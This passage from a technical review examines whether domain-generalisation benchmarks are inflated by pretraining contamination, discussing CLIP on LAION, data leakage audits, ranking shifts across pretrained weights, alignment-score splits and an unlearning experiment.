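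Sketches of other objects did not always help. When the sketches showed classes that were also possible answers in the test, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the shortcut that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it had seen as sketches.

The meaning of the 30.1% in the second row also depends on how domains are defined. DomainNet treats clipart, paintings and sketches as separate domains, so a model that learns from clipart and paintings to recognise sketches is generalising across domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat them as a single rendition domain. Some of the 22-point difference between their two models would therefore count as generalisation under DomainNet's narrower definition and as contamination under theirs.

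### What the remaining 17.8% shows

Guessing would score well under 1% on these test sets, which have between 200 and about 1,000 classes. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs can therefore recognise some drawings, which is better evidence of generalisation to a new style than any score from ordinary CLIP. Models that had trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

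The true figure could be lower than 17.8%, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time leaves about a million wrong images in 57 million, and even a small number of renditions can help a lot. It could also be higher for a collection with more varied photographs, because the strict threshold excluded more than half of the natural images.

The model trained on the random sample learned from photographs and renditions together, and much of what it learned from photographs may have helped with drawings only once it had seen some. It would therefore be wrong to divide the 39.6% into 17.8 points of generalisation and 21.8 points of contamination.

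The result changes how we should read methods that preserve pretrained features, such as WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the ability they preserve in CLIP probably depends heavily on drawings in the pretraining data. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist mostly of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION, so exposure to renditions can't explain CLIP's robustness there. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained every model from scratch and tested it without adaptation, so they did not measure how much of an adaptation method's gain would disappear without drawings in the pretraining data.

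Their evidence comes from only one pair of domains, which can be separated fairly well by texture. It would be much harder to build a classifier that removes every image resembling those of a particular hospital or camera-trap site. They also trained a small network, ViT-B/32, on at most 57 million images. They expect the result to hold at larger scale because the ratio stayed steady from 4 to 57 million images. This is plausible, but LAION-400M is seven times as large as their largest dataset, and LAION-2B is about 35 times as large.

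They did not control which objects appeared in each dataset either. Some objects, such as dragons, are drawn more often than they are photographed, so removing renditions also removes most examples of those classes. Part of the loss may therefore come from missing objects rather than missing styles.

### Contamination in other benchmarks

Most audits only count overlaps and compare scores, because retraining a large model is expensive. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched LAION for identical and nearly identical copies of test images. It found copies of 10.7% of the test images from OpenImages, 9.6% from TextCaps, 4.6% each from ImageNet and COCO, and 1.8% from Flickr30k.

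They then tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION on ImageNet's validation images. It got 54.2% right overall, 60.2% of those with an identical copy in LAION and 67.7% of those with a nearly identical one. Excluding the nearly identical group lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points. The model scored lower on images with identical copies than on those with near-copies, whereas memorising particular images should have made it score at least as high. This suggests that many of the images with copies in LAION were simply easier, although the identical group had only 271 images.

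Leaked images can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images that also appear in ImageNet's training set, 778 of them with a different label. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 29% of these 778 right, compared with 80% of all validation images, presumably because it had learned the other label. Accuracy may also be lower because some of these images show two objects and are hard to label consistently.

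In medicine, the overlap seems to be mostly similar images rather than copies. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a collection that they say is common in pretraining data. In SLAKE-En, a benchmark of questions about medical scans, one image encoder flagged 19 images (19.8%) as having a very close match, and a second flagged four. When they inspected all 20 images flagged by either encoder, at most one was a true copy. The others matched figures that showed the same view, such as a frontal chest X-ray, of a different patient.

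Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities that four models assigned to correct answers about flagged and unflagged images, but did not measure accuracy. The average difference in log probability per token ranged from −0.22 to +0.27, so there was no consistent advantage. A general model with no known training on medical questions showed a difference of +0.03. This is good evidence against a large benefit from the closest matches. It is weak evidence about domain contamination, because the unflagged images are also medical scans and the models may have had just as much exposure to those.

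They also looked for signs that models had seen the questions themselves. A model that has never seen a benchmark should not assign unusually high probability to the order in which the questions were released. On a public copy of another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models they tested did so, while an older general model did not. This suggests that the five models had seen the questions, but again the effect on accuracy is unknown.

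The largest measured effects of leakage are in forecasting. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasting models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, 94% had been used to train at least one of the models. They also report a comparison of two versions of the Moirai model, one of which had seen a small part of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the rest of the training data also differed between the versions. Also, among the models that had not seen the test data, the large one did much worse than the small one on some long forecasts.

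Information about a forecasting target can also leak through other series from the same period. In an experiment described by Meyer and colleagues, a model predicted passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without training on any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and road traffic ended before the test period, and 248 when that data also covered the test period. This is closer to domain contamination than to copying, but it is less defensible than CLIP's exposure to drawings. Old sketches still help CLIP classify new ones, but someone forecasting next month's metro traffic won't have next month's bus figures.

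Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when the related series are a small part of the training data. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast a different index, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Fewer than 1% of the training observations contained the leaked information. Until the start of May, the model trained with the leaked data had an average error about 12% lower and did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the average errors were almost identical.

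## Whether the best method stays the best when the pretrained weights change

Knowing what the pretraining data contained does not tell us which adaptation methods benefit from it, but running the same methods from different starting weights can. If a benchmark measures how well each method learns from the source domains, the better methods should stay ahead whichever weights they start from. When Yu and colleagues tried this with ten algorithms, the ranking changed.

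Whether the ranking of methods changes with the pretrained weights cannot settle whether there is leakage. The ranking may change because a method suits one kind of feature better than another, and it might stay the same despite leakage if the same methods are good at exploiting every set of weights.

### Ten algorithms from four starting points

Six of the ten algorithms are enough to show the pattern. SWAD averages parameters over the course of training. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across source domains, and Fishr matches the variance of gradients (the directions in which the training examples push the parameters) across those domains. RSC (Representation Self-Challenging) suppresses the features that respond most strongly to the training images, so that the network has to use others too. SagNet trains the network to rely less on an image's style. Mixup trains on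 blends of two images and their labels.

The table gives each algorithm's gain over ERM in points. The first three columns show averages across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. The last column covers only DomainNet and NICO++, because the other datasets are too small for training from random weights.

| Algorithm | Supervised ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 ViT-B/16 | Random ResNet-50 |
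|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +5.4 |
| *Accuracy of ERM* | *69.6* | *65.7* | *71.8* | *41.2* |

Fishr and SagNet rank third and fourth of the ten methods with supervised weights, but eighth and ninth with MoCo-v2 weights. RSC moves the other way, from seventh, below ERM, to second.

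Yu and colleagues treat training from random weights as the safest test, because random weights hold no information about the target. They compared the other leaderboards with it using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and $n$ is the number of algorithms. It is 1 when two orders agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with training from scratch was 0.261 for supervised weights, 0.576 for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 for MoCo-v3. Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised weights are the better substitute for training from scratch, and see this as further evidence that they leak less.

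### How firm the new ranking is

Ten algorithms are too few for precise correlations. A correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), which ranked pretrained networks on images from swallowed capsule cameras, found a correlation of 0.264 between two test sets. Its p-value was 0.433, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong about 43% of the time.

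Removing a single algorithm, CORAL, also changes the three correlations a great deal, to 0.50, 0.80 and 0.87. If we restrict every leaderboard to DomainNet and NICO++, they are 0.26, 0.49 and 0.71. Supervised weights have the lowest correlation each time, so Yu and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the difference, but its size is very uncertain. The supervised leaderboard also has a correlation of 0.60 with the MoCo-v3 leaderboard, as high as the correlation between MoCo-v3 and training from scratch, although this is partly because the algorithm MMD comes last on both the supervised and MoCo-v3 leaderboards.

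Many of the gaps between algorithms are tiny. With MoCo-v3 weights, less than 0.2 points separate second place from sixth, while the error margins on single datasets reach 1.3 points, so RSC's second place means little. RSC's rise with MoCo-v2 is more convincing, because it beats ERM on all five datasets, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. SagNet's fall is partly due to an error in the summary table, which gives it 59.2% on OfficeHome, while the detailed results give 61.2%. With the higher figure, SagNet trails ERM by only 0.1 points and ranks seventh.

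The leaderboards differ in more than their weights. Most of the supervised scores come from DomainBed's published results, and those for SWAD and Fishr come from the papers that introduced them. For the new leaderboards, Yu and colleagues held out two target domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++, which leaves fewer source domains. They also tried fewer settings. The MoCo-v3 leaderboard also uses a different architecture.

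Training length matters a lot. DomainBed trained for 5,000 steps on DomainNet, while the new leaderboards use 15,000. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, found that this change alone raised ERM from 40.9% to 44.0%. If we put 44.0% into the supervised leaderboard, ERM's average rises to 70.2%, level with Fishr and SagNet, though they would probably gain from longer training too. MMD, which matches the distribution of features across domains, rose from 23.4% on DomainNet with supervised weights to 39.3% with MoCo-v2. Weaker weights can hardly explain a gain of 16 points, but Yu and colleagues had also changed the range of settings for MMD because its training loss was not falling.

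The comparison is cleanest on NICO++, where Yu and colleagues ran all ten algorithms themselves. Moving from supervised to MoCo-v2 weights changes RSC's gain over ERM from +0.6 to +3.1 points, Fishr's from +0.9 to −0.1 and SagNet's from +1.1 to −0.9. So some of the reordering remains even when no scores are borrowed from other papers, though the number of target domains still differs.

Training from scratch is also not a neutral way to compare methods. On NICO++, Mixup beats ERM by almost 10 points when training starts from random weights, but by only 1.4 when it starts from supervised pretrained weights. A large network with no pretraining overfits easily, and Mixup counteracts this by blending images. The ranking from scratch therefore partly reflects how well each method works with too little data, not how well it generalises across domains.

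### What SWAD's lead shows

SWAD comes first with all three sets of pretrained weights. When models are trained from scratch, it comes first only on DomainNet, and Mixup has a higher average over both datasets (46.7% against 46.4%). Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that SWAD also comes first from scratch.

If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, SWAD returns

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

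SWAD starts averaging weights when the loss on held-out source images first stops falling, and stops when that loss has risen past a set tolerance. An older method, stochastic weight averaging, uses only a few snapshots from late in training. Cha and colleagues argue that the average works because it lies in a flat region, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. A domain shift moves the loss surface, which should affect a model in the middle of a flat region less than one at its edge. They prove a bound on the target error that depends both on this flatness and on how much the source and target differ, but SWAD does not reduce that difference.

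Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, offer a different explanation. Models from separate training runs often disagree on unfamiliar images. If $f$ is one such model and $\bar f$ combines the predictions of all of them, the expected loss of a single model splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f, f)].$$

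CE is the usual classification loss, and KL measures how far a single model's predictions are from the combined ones. Since KL is never negative, combining the models can only lower the expected loss. Averaging the parameters of one run gives about the same benefit without training several networks.

Averaging also makes it easier to choose when to stop training. Arpit and colleagues trained a network on TerraIncognita and tracked how well its accuracy on source images predicted its accuracy at a new camera site. Across the four sites, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.30 without averaging and between 0.52 and 0.90 with it. Zhao and colleagues saw large swings in test error with self-supervised weights and added SWAD to steady them. This steadying may be part of why SWAD does so well with MoCo.

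Neither explanation depends on the pretrained weights containing information about the target domain, and SWAD's gain is largest with no pretraining at all. This is good evidence that a method can lead these leaderboards for reasons other than leakage. It does not show that SWAD learns what the source domains have in common, because averaging also helps on the domains used for training. When Arpit and colleagues tested a simpler form of averaging on OfficeHome, it raised accuracy more on the training domains (from 77.1% to 83.6%) than on new ones (from 66.6% to 70.6%).

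Better training does not explain everything, however. On PACS, Cha and colleagues compared SWAD with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. On familiar domains, SWAD scored 97.7% and CutMix 97.6%, but on new domains SWAD reached 87.1% and CutMix only 83.8%, below ERM's 85.3%. Accuracy on familiar domains therefore cannot explain SWAD's advantage over CutMix on new ones. Adding CORAL to SWAD raised the average over the five main DomainBed datasets from 66.9% to 67.3%, so matching features across domains may contribute a little more.

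SWAD's gain of 3.3 points with supervised weights is somewhat inflated, because SWAD trained three times as long on DomainNet as the ERM it is compared with. Over a longer-trained ERM, the gain is about 2.7 points.

### Later comparisons of methods and weights

SWAD did not keep its lead with larger pretraining sets. Arpit and colleagues list results for SWAD and for MIRO, which penalises features for moving away from their pretrained values. SWAD led by 66.9% to 65.9% with ImageNet weights, but MIRO led by 74.1% to 73.2% with a larger network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. This would make sense if preserving features helps more when the features are better. But most of MIRO's lead came from the PACS dataset, and simple averaging scored higher than both methods, at 75.6%.

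The gain of simple averaging over ERM also grew with the amount of pretraining data. It was 2.5 points with ImageNet weights, 3.9 with weights from a billion Instagram images, and 5.0 with weights from 3.6 billion, though the network in the last case was also three times as large.

Comparisons across laboratories are risky, though. With the same Instagram weights, Arpit and colleagues got 70.6% from ERM, while the MIRO paper reports 68.0%. That difference is larger than most gaps between methods. IRM, which looks for features on which the same last layer is best in every source domain, is a more extreme case. It trails ERM by 1.7 points in DomainBed's results with ImageNet weights. With CLIP, *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 75.8% for IRM, while the MIRO paper reports only 61.1% for ERM. A difference in how the two groups fine-tuned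 CLIP is a more likely explanation than a real advantage of nearly 15 points for IRM.

In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the ranking of domain adaptation methods, which also train on unlabelled target images, clearly changed with the pretrained network. On OfficeHome with an ImageNet ResNet-50, MDD scored 71.7%, CDAN 69.7% and DANN, the oldest of the three, 63.9%. With a large transformer pretrained on about ten times as many images, CDAN led with 88.4%, and DANN (86.6%) had caught up with MDD (86.5%). On DomainNet with this transformer, MDD scored lower than a model trained without adaptation. The ResNet scores came from earlier papers, and the network changed along with the pretraining data, so the study shows that rankings can change but not which difference was responsible.

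Hwang and colleagues kept the network design the same, so their results on altered versions of ImageNet are better controlled. WiSE-FT did better than linear probing when both used ImageNet weights, but far worse when both used LAION-2B weights. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports on more methods from the same benchmark. Combining weight averaging with techniques that limit forgetting came first or second on networks pretrained on ImageNet-based datasets.

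Gains can also shrink because the baseline score is already close to the maximum. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compared ERM on PACS with a version that also uses information about each image's domain. The advantage of using domain information tended to fall as the CLIP and DINOv2 models got larger. But ERM already reached 98.6% with the largest CLIP model, so no method could have beaten it by more than 1.4 points.

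The broadest recent comparison is in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026), and it includes RISE, which trains a network to imitate CLIP. Starting from an ImageNet ResNet-50, RISE scored 68.3% and MIRO 65.9%. Starting from CLIP, RISE scored 71.5% and MIRO 73.7%, both below the 75.7% of a linear probe on CLIP's frozen features. The reversal makes sense because RISE can transfer what CLIP has learned to a ResNet-50, while a network that starts from CLIP already has it. Part of RISE's lead with ImageNet weights therefore comes from CLIP's pretraining. Many of these scores are taken from other papers, so some of the difference may again come from tuning.

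Lyou and colleagues' own method pulls each image's features towards a fixed text vector for its class, taken from CLIP's text network, and makes the features within a class more alike. It scored highest with every set of weights they tried. They included DINOv2 because of Yu and colleagues' concern about leakage. With DINOv2, most other methods stayed close to the linear probe, while theirs kept a clear lead. They infer that their gains do not come only from exposure to the test domains during pretraining.

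However, the text vectors also come from pretraining, and changing the image network's weights does not change them. Lyou and colleagues also tried replacing them with random vectors, using the ImageNet ResNet-50. On OfficeHome, accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 76.6%, still above the best earlier method, so most of the gain there did not depend on CLIP. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 36.4%, below the 41.2% they list for a linear probe.

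## Whether adaptation methods help where pretraining is weak

Changing the pretrained weights affects a model's results on every test image at once. Another approach is to keep the same weights and look at the test images that the pretrained model handles badly. If a method gains only by preserving what the model learned in pretraining, its gains should mostly disappear on those images. Teterwak and colleagues tried this on the five main DomainBed datasets with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-400M.

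### A score for how well the model knows an image

Their alignment score compares an image $I$ with a phrase $T$ that names its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". If $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks before adaptation, the score is

$$s(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a higher score means a better match. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images that scored below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels. They also discarded the few above 0.40, where the name of the object often appears as text in the picture and CLIP can simply read it. They then split the remaining images at 0.21 into in-pretraining data, above the threshold, and out-of-pretraining data, below it. The split affects only the test, since every method trained on the complete source domains.

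Teterwak and colleagues chose 0.21 as the dividing point because the accuracy of adapted models starts to climb there, and they call the choice "somewhat subjective". The split therefore builds in a drop in accuracy from one group to the other. Comparing methods within each group is more informative, as is comparing them with an upper-bound model that has also trained on labelled images from the target domain.

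The name "out-of-pretraining" is slightly misleading, because the score doesn't measure whether similar images were in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some target images in LAION. They also split the test images by similarity to the nearest LAION image, the quantity that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had controlled by pruning. On DomainNet, accuracy was 61.4% for the more similar images and 55.3% for the less similar ones, a small difference, and on VLCS the less similar images had the higher accuracy. Alignment predicts accuracy far better, but it has the advantage of being computed from the correct label.

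The score also ignores how well an image matches the wrong labels. If an image scores 0.19 with "dog", its true class, and at most 0.15 with every other class, CLIP classifies it correctly, yet it counts as out-of-pretraining. An image that scores 0.25 with "coyote", its true class, and 0.26 with "dog" counts as in-pretraining, but CLIP gets it wrong. Such cases seem to be common. Without adaptation, the model correctly classifies 81.4% of the out-of-pretraining images in PACS, which has only seven classes, but 36.8% of the in-pretraining images in TerraIncognita.

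### Gains on both sides of the split

Teterwak and colleagues tested ERM, nine other methods and two combinations. The table compares ERM with CLIPood, which keeps CLIP's text-based classifier and averages parameters during training. The rows without TerraIncognita are averages of the other four datasets.

| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | ERM | CLIPood | Upper-bound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
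| In-pretraining, all five datasets | 79.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| In-pretraining, without TerraIncognita | 89.6 | 78.4 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| In-pretraining, TerraIncognita | 36.8 | 42.0 | 63.5 | 93.4 |
| Out-of-pretraining, all five datasets | 48.1 | 47.0 | 57.1 | 75.8 |
| Out-of-pretraining, without TerraIncognita | 59.0 | 54.6 | 66.4 | 74.0 |
| Out-of-pretraining, TerraIncognita | 4.5 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 83.2 |

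CLIPood beats ERM by 13.6 points on in-pretraining images and by 10.1 points on out-of-pretraining images. The first gain closes 68% of the gap between ERM and the upper-bound model, but the second closes only 35%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and largely fail to learn new features that generalise.

That reading is too strong, because much of the contrast comes from the camera-trap images in TerraIncognita. Without that dataset, CLIPood gains 11.6 points over ERM on in-pretraining images and 11.8 on out-of-pretraining images, so its advantage does not shrink. It then closes 96% of the gap on in-pretraining images and 61% on out-of-pretraining images. A difference remains, but the method still helps substantially on poorly matched images.

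Comparing both methods with zero-shot CLIP also separates what CLIPood adds from the accuracy that ERM loses. On in-pretraining images outside TerraIncognita, ERM scores 11 points below zero-shot CLIP and CLIPood scores less than half a point above it, so nearly all of CLIPood's lead over ERM there comes from preserving accuracy that CLIP already had. On out-of-pretraining images from the same four datasets, ERM scores only 4.4 points below zero-shot CLIP and CLIPood scores 7.4 points above it. The gain that preservation can't explain is therefore mainly on the images that pretraining handled worst, which is the opposite of what one would expect if CLIPood learned nothing from the source domains.

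Some of those 7.4 points may come from selection. The out-of-pretraining images are those on which this CLIP model did badly, so almost any change to the model is likely to correct some of its errors. But selection can't easily explain CLIPood's lead over ERM. If anything, it works against CLIPood, which stays closer to the original model and should keep more of its mistakes.

The counts for PACS show the same pattern image by image. CLIPood corrected 70 of the 211 in-pretraining images that unadapted CLIP misclassified (33%) and 62 of the 160 out-of-pretraining ones (39%). It also misclassified 179 in-pretraining images that CLIP had classified correctly, but only 15 such out-of-pretraining images. CLIPood left most out-of-pretraining errors uncorrected, as Teterwak and colleagues stress, but it left an even larger share of in-pretraining errors uncorrected.

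They also point out that newer methods have no advantage on out-of-pretraining data. CLIPood scores 57.1% there, while an older combination, MIRO with the simple parameter averaging of Arpit and colleagues, scores 57.2%. But CLIPood leads by only 0.6 points on in-pretraining data (84.7% to 84.1%), so its advantage was small to begin with. Across all twelve adapted models, the methods that do best on in-pretraining data also tend to do best on out-of-pretraining data, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two averages.

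TerraIncognita is the exception, and it matters most because it is the only dataset where the pretrained model recognises almost none of the out-of-pretraining images. The rank correlation between in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining images is only 0.34. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning ranks last of the twelve methods on in-pretraining images but second on the rest, with 23.1%, while CLIPood falls from first to seventh. This is closer to the misleading ranking that Yu and colleagues feared. Even so, the best score, 24.9%, is more than five times CLIP's score without adaptation, so training on the source images did help the models recognise animals at a new site.

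### The upper-bound model is not an upper bound

On the out-of-pretraining images of OfficeHome, CLIPood scores 63.9% and the upper-bound model 61.9%, although only the upper-bound model trained on the target domain. CLIPood's lead may be due to chance. The upper-bound model trained on 80% of the images from all domains and was tested on the other 20%. The published accuracies imply that about 9% of OfficeHome is out-of-pretraining, so the upper-bound model was tested on fewer than 300 such images, and a two-point difference is about six of them.

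The in-pretraining results suggest that the upper bound is too low. On PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, unadapted CLIP beats the upper-bound model by between 0.4 and 2.1 points. Training on labelled target images should not make a model worse on the target, so fine-tuning has probably damaged this model in the way that preservation methods try to prevent. An upper-bound model trained with CLIPood would presumably score higher. CLIPood's shares of 96% and 61% are therefore probably too high, and we can't tell which would fall more.

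On TerraIncognita, the bias may go the other way. Camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal in quick succession. Teterwak and colleagues do not mention keeping such pictures in the same split, so the upper-bound model may have trained on near-copies of its test images. Part of the 63-point gap between CLIPood and this model on out-of-pretraining images could then come from the upper-bound model memorising scenes, which a method without target data cannot do.

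### Unfamiliar images and difficult ones

A low alignment score can mean that pretraining covered an image poorly, or that the image is hard for any model. An earlier release of the split, *DomainBed-(Easy/Hard)*, called the groups "Easy" and "Hard", which may describe them better. Even the upper-bound model, which has seen the target domain, falls from 91.0% to 75.8% between the groups. This drop is more than half the size of CLIPood's, which is 27.6 points. When TerraIncognita is excluded, the proportion is about 70%.

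Teterwak and colleagues looked for what distinguishes the groups, and much of what they found is ordinary difficulty, where the picture mostly shows something other than the labelled object, rather than a new domain. In one VLCS collection, cars with low scores tend to be in front of historical buildings. In OfficeHome, beds score low when the picture shows a whole child's bedroom. Using an object detector to measure how much of each picture the labelled object fills, they found that pictures with larger objects tended to score higher in every dataset except TerraIncognita.

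Results from other networks are similar. Teterwak and colleagues kept the split from OpenCLIP and adapted two more pretrained models with MIRO and parameter averaging. On OfficeHome, DINOv2 scored 87.4% on in-pretraining images and 58.9% on the others, almost the same drop as OpenCLIP's (90.7% to 60.0%). They attribute the agreement to similar pretraining data from the web. But DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so a poor match between an image and a phrase in OpenCLIP is not direct evidence of what DINOv2 learned. Both models score much lower on the same group of images, which suggests that the images themselves are hard or badly labelled.

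The out-of-pretraining group still contains wrong labels. Teterwak and colleagues checked 100 random images per dataset in each range of scores. Between 0.15 and 0.20, a range inside this group, 23% of the labels they checked were wrong in TerraIncognita, 12% in OfficeHome, 11% in DomainNet, 3% in VLCS and none in PACS. A model that recognised every object in this range could still lose more than ten points of accuracy on each of the first three datasets.

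The cleaning also probably discarded mostly correctly labelled images from VLCS and PACS. It removed 12.4% of all images in VLCS, but only 9% of the labels in the range from 0.10 to 0.15 were wrong. In PACS, 5% of the labels in that range were wrong. The discarded images were the ones CLIP matched worst, so those with correct labels were the best candidates for data that pretraining did not cover.

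Some images may be poorly matched because of their class names. "Marker" and "toys" dominate the out-of-pretraining group in OfficeHome, and "person" dominates it in PACS and VLCS. CLIP's image network may represent a marker pen well without connecting it to the word "marker". *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) studies a similar missing link in LLaVA, which joins a pretrained image network to a language model. When the training pairs of images and text left out a concept such as the zebra, the combined model failed to detect it, even though each part can represent the concept on its own. In domain generalisation, the source domains contain labelled examples of every class, so adaptation can supply the missing link. Some of CLIPood's gain on poorly matched images may come from learning which objects are labelled "marker". The model would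 really be learning this from source data and carrying it over to a new domain, but it is easier than learning to recognise an unfamiliar style.

Teterwak and colleagues offer another argument that methods learn little from source data. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights with parameter averaging scored 28.0% across the five datasets, while CLIP scored 73.6% with the same method. But the ResNet-50 scored 7.6% on DomainNet, whereas Yu and colleagues' network, also trained from random weights and with one fewer source domain, averaged 33.3% over the same six domains. The low score therefore reflects how briefly or gently the ResNet-50 was trained more than how much it could have learned from the source data.

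### Making CLIP forget a domain

Son and colleagues took a more direct approach and tried to remove knowledge from CLIP before adapting it. They fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, counting each domain of PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita as a separate dataset.

They first gave each dataset an OOD score, the average of an image part and a text part. The image part estimated how much the dataset's images differ from ImageNet's. For the text part, they gave CLIP the class names from both the dataset and ImageNet, and measured how much probability it assigned to the names found only in the dataset. The OOD score correlated at −0.756 with how much fine-tuning on ImageNet improved on zero-shot accuracy. The text part alone correlated at −0.608, and the image part alone at only −0.099.

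A high score does not mean that pretraining was weak, because the score measures distance from the source. Flowers, cars and food have the highest scores, between 85.6 and 90.3, yet CLIP classified 60.1%, 52.2% and 80.2% of their images correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet cut these figures to 30.8%, 20.0% and 50.3%, so the correlation largely reflects how much accuracy CLIP loses on classes that ImageNet lacks. The score is also a rough measure of visual novelty, since it places slides of human tissue (40.0) closer to ImageNet than the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch (42.8).

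The unlearning experiment addresses the question more directly. Son and colleagues trained CLIP to forget DomainNet while keeping its general abilities. To preserve those abilities, they continued training it on 595,000 captioned images. To make it forget DomainNet, they attached a small classifier trained to distinguish features of DomainNet images from features of random noise, and trained the image network to make that classifier fail. If this works perfectly, the rest of the model cannot distinguish DomainNet images from noise. They did not use DomainNet as the final test, because unlearning the test data would have penalised methods that stay close to the pretrained weights.

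They then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet with several methods. In the table, FT is a form of fine-tuning that continues to compare images with text. For MIRO and WiSE-FT, which both keep the model close to the pretrained one, the table only has results after unlearning.

| Test set | FT, original CLIP | CLIPood, original CLIP | FT, after unlearning | CLIPood, after unlearning | WiSE-FT, after unlearning | MIRO, after unlearning |
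|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 69.1 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.3 | 40.5 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 55.8 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 33.2 |

After unlearning, MIRO scores higher than fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 (62.7% vs. 58.4%) but lower on ImageNet-R (33.2% vs. 52.6%). Son and colleagues take this as evidence that methods that rely on pretrained weights perform poorly once the relevant knowledge is gone.

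The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Without a result for MIRO on the original CLIP, we don't know whether unlearning contributed to its low score on ImageNet-R. MIRO and WiSE-FT also classified images with a new last layer instead of matching them to text, which could itself lower accuracy on renditions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a CLIP model that had not undergone unlearning lowered its ImageNet-R score by 12 points.

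CLIPood is the only one of the three preservation methods with results from both before and after unlearning. On ImageNet-R, it already trailed fine-tuning by 10.6 points before unlearning, and the gap shrank to 6.8 afterwards. On ImageNet-Sketch, its lead over fine-tuning fell from 5.2 points to 0.6, which is closer to what Son and colleagues expected. But its lead also disappeared on ImageNet itself, which suggests that the weights it tries to preserve had become worse in general. WiSE-FT still beat fine-tuning on sketches by 5.3 points after unlearning.

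### Forgotten or only suppressed

How to read these results depends on what the unlearning did to CLIP. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its quick drawings. But DomainNet also contains ordinary photographs, so the procedure was bound to affect much more than drawings. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 30.6% on photographs of cars and from 80.2% to 66.3% on food. The average over all 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Continued training on the captioned images without unlearning lowered it only to 49.7%, so most of the damage came from the unlearning.

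The effect on drawings was also inconsistent. Accuracy fell only from 32.3% to 30.7% (27.4% according to the appendix) on ImageNet-Sketch, but from 83.3% to 30.0% on the sketches in PACS. If CLIP had lost its knowledge of sketches as a style, accuracy should have fallen by more similar amounts on the two test sets.

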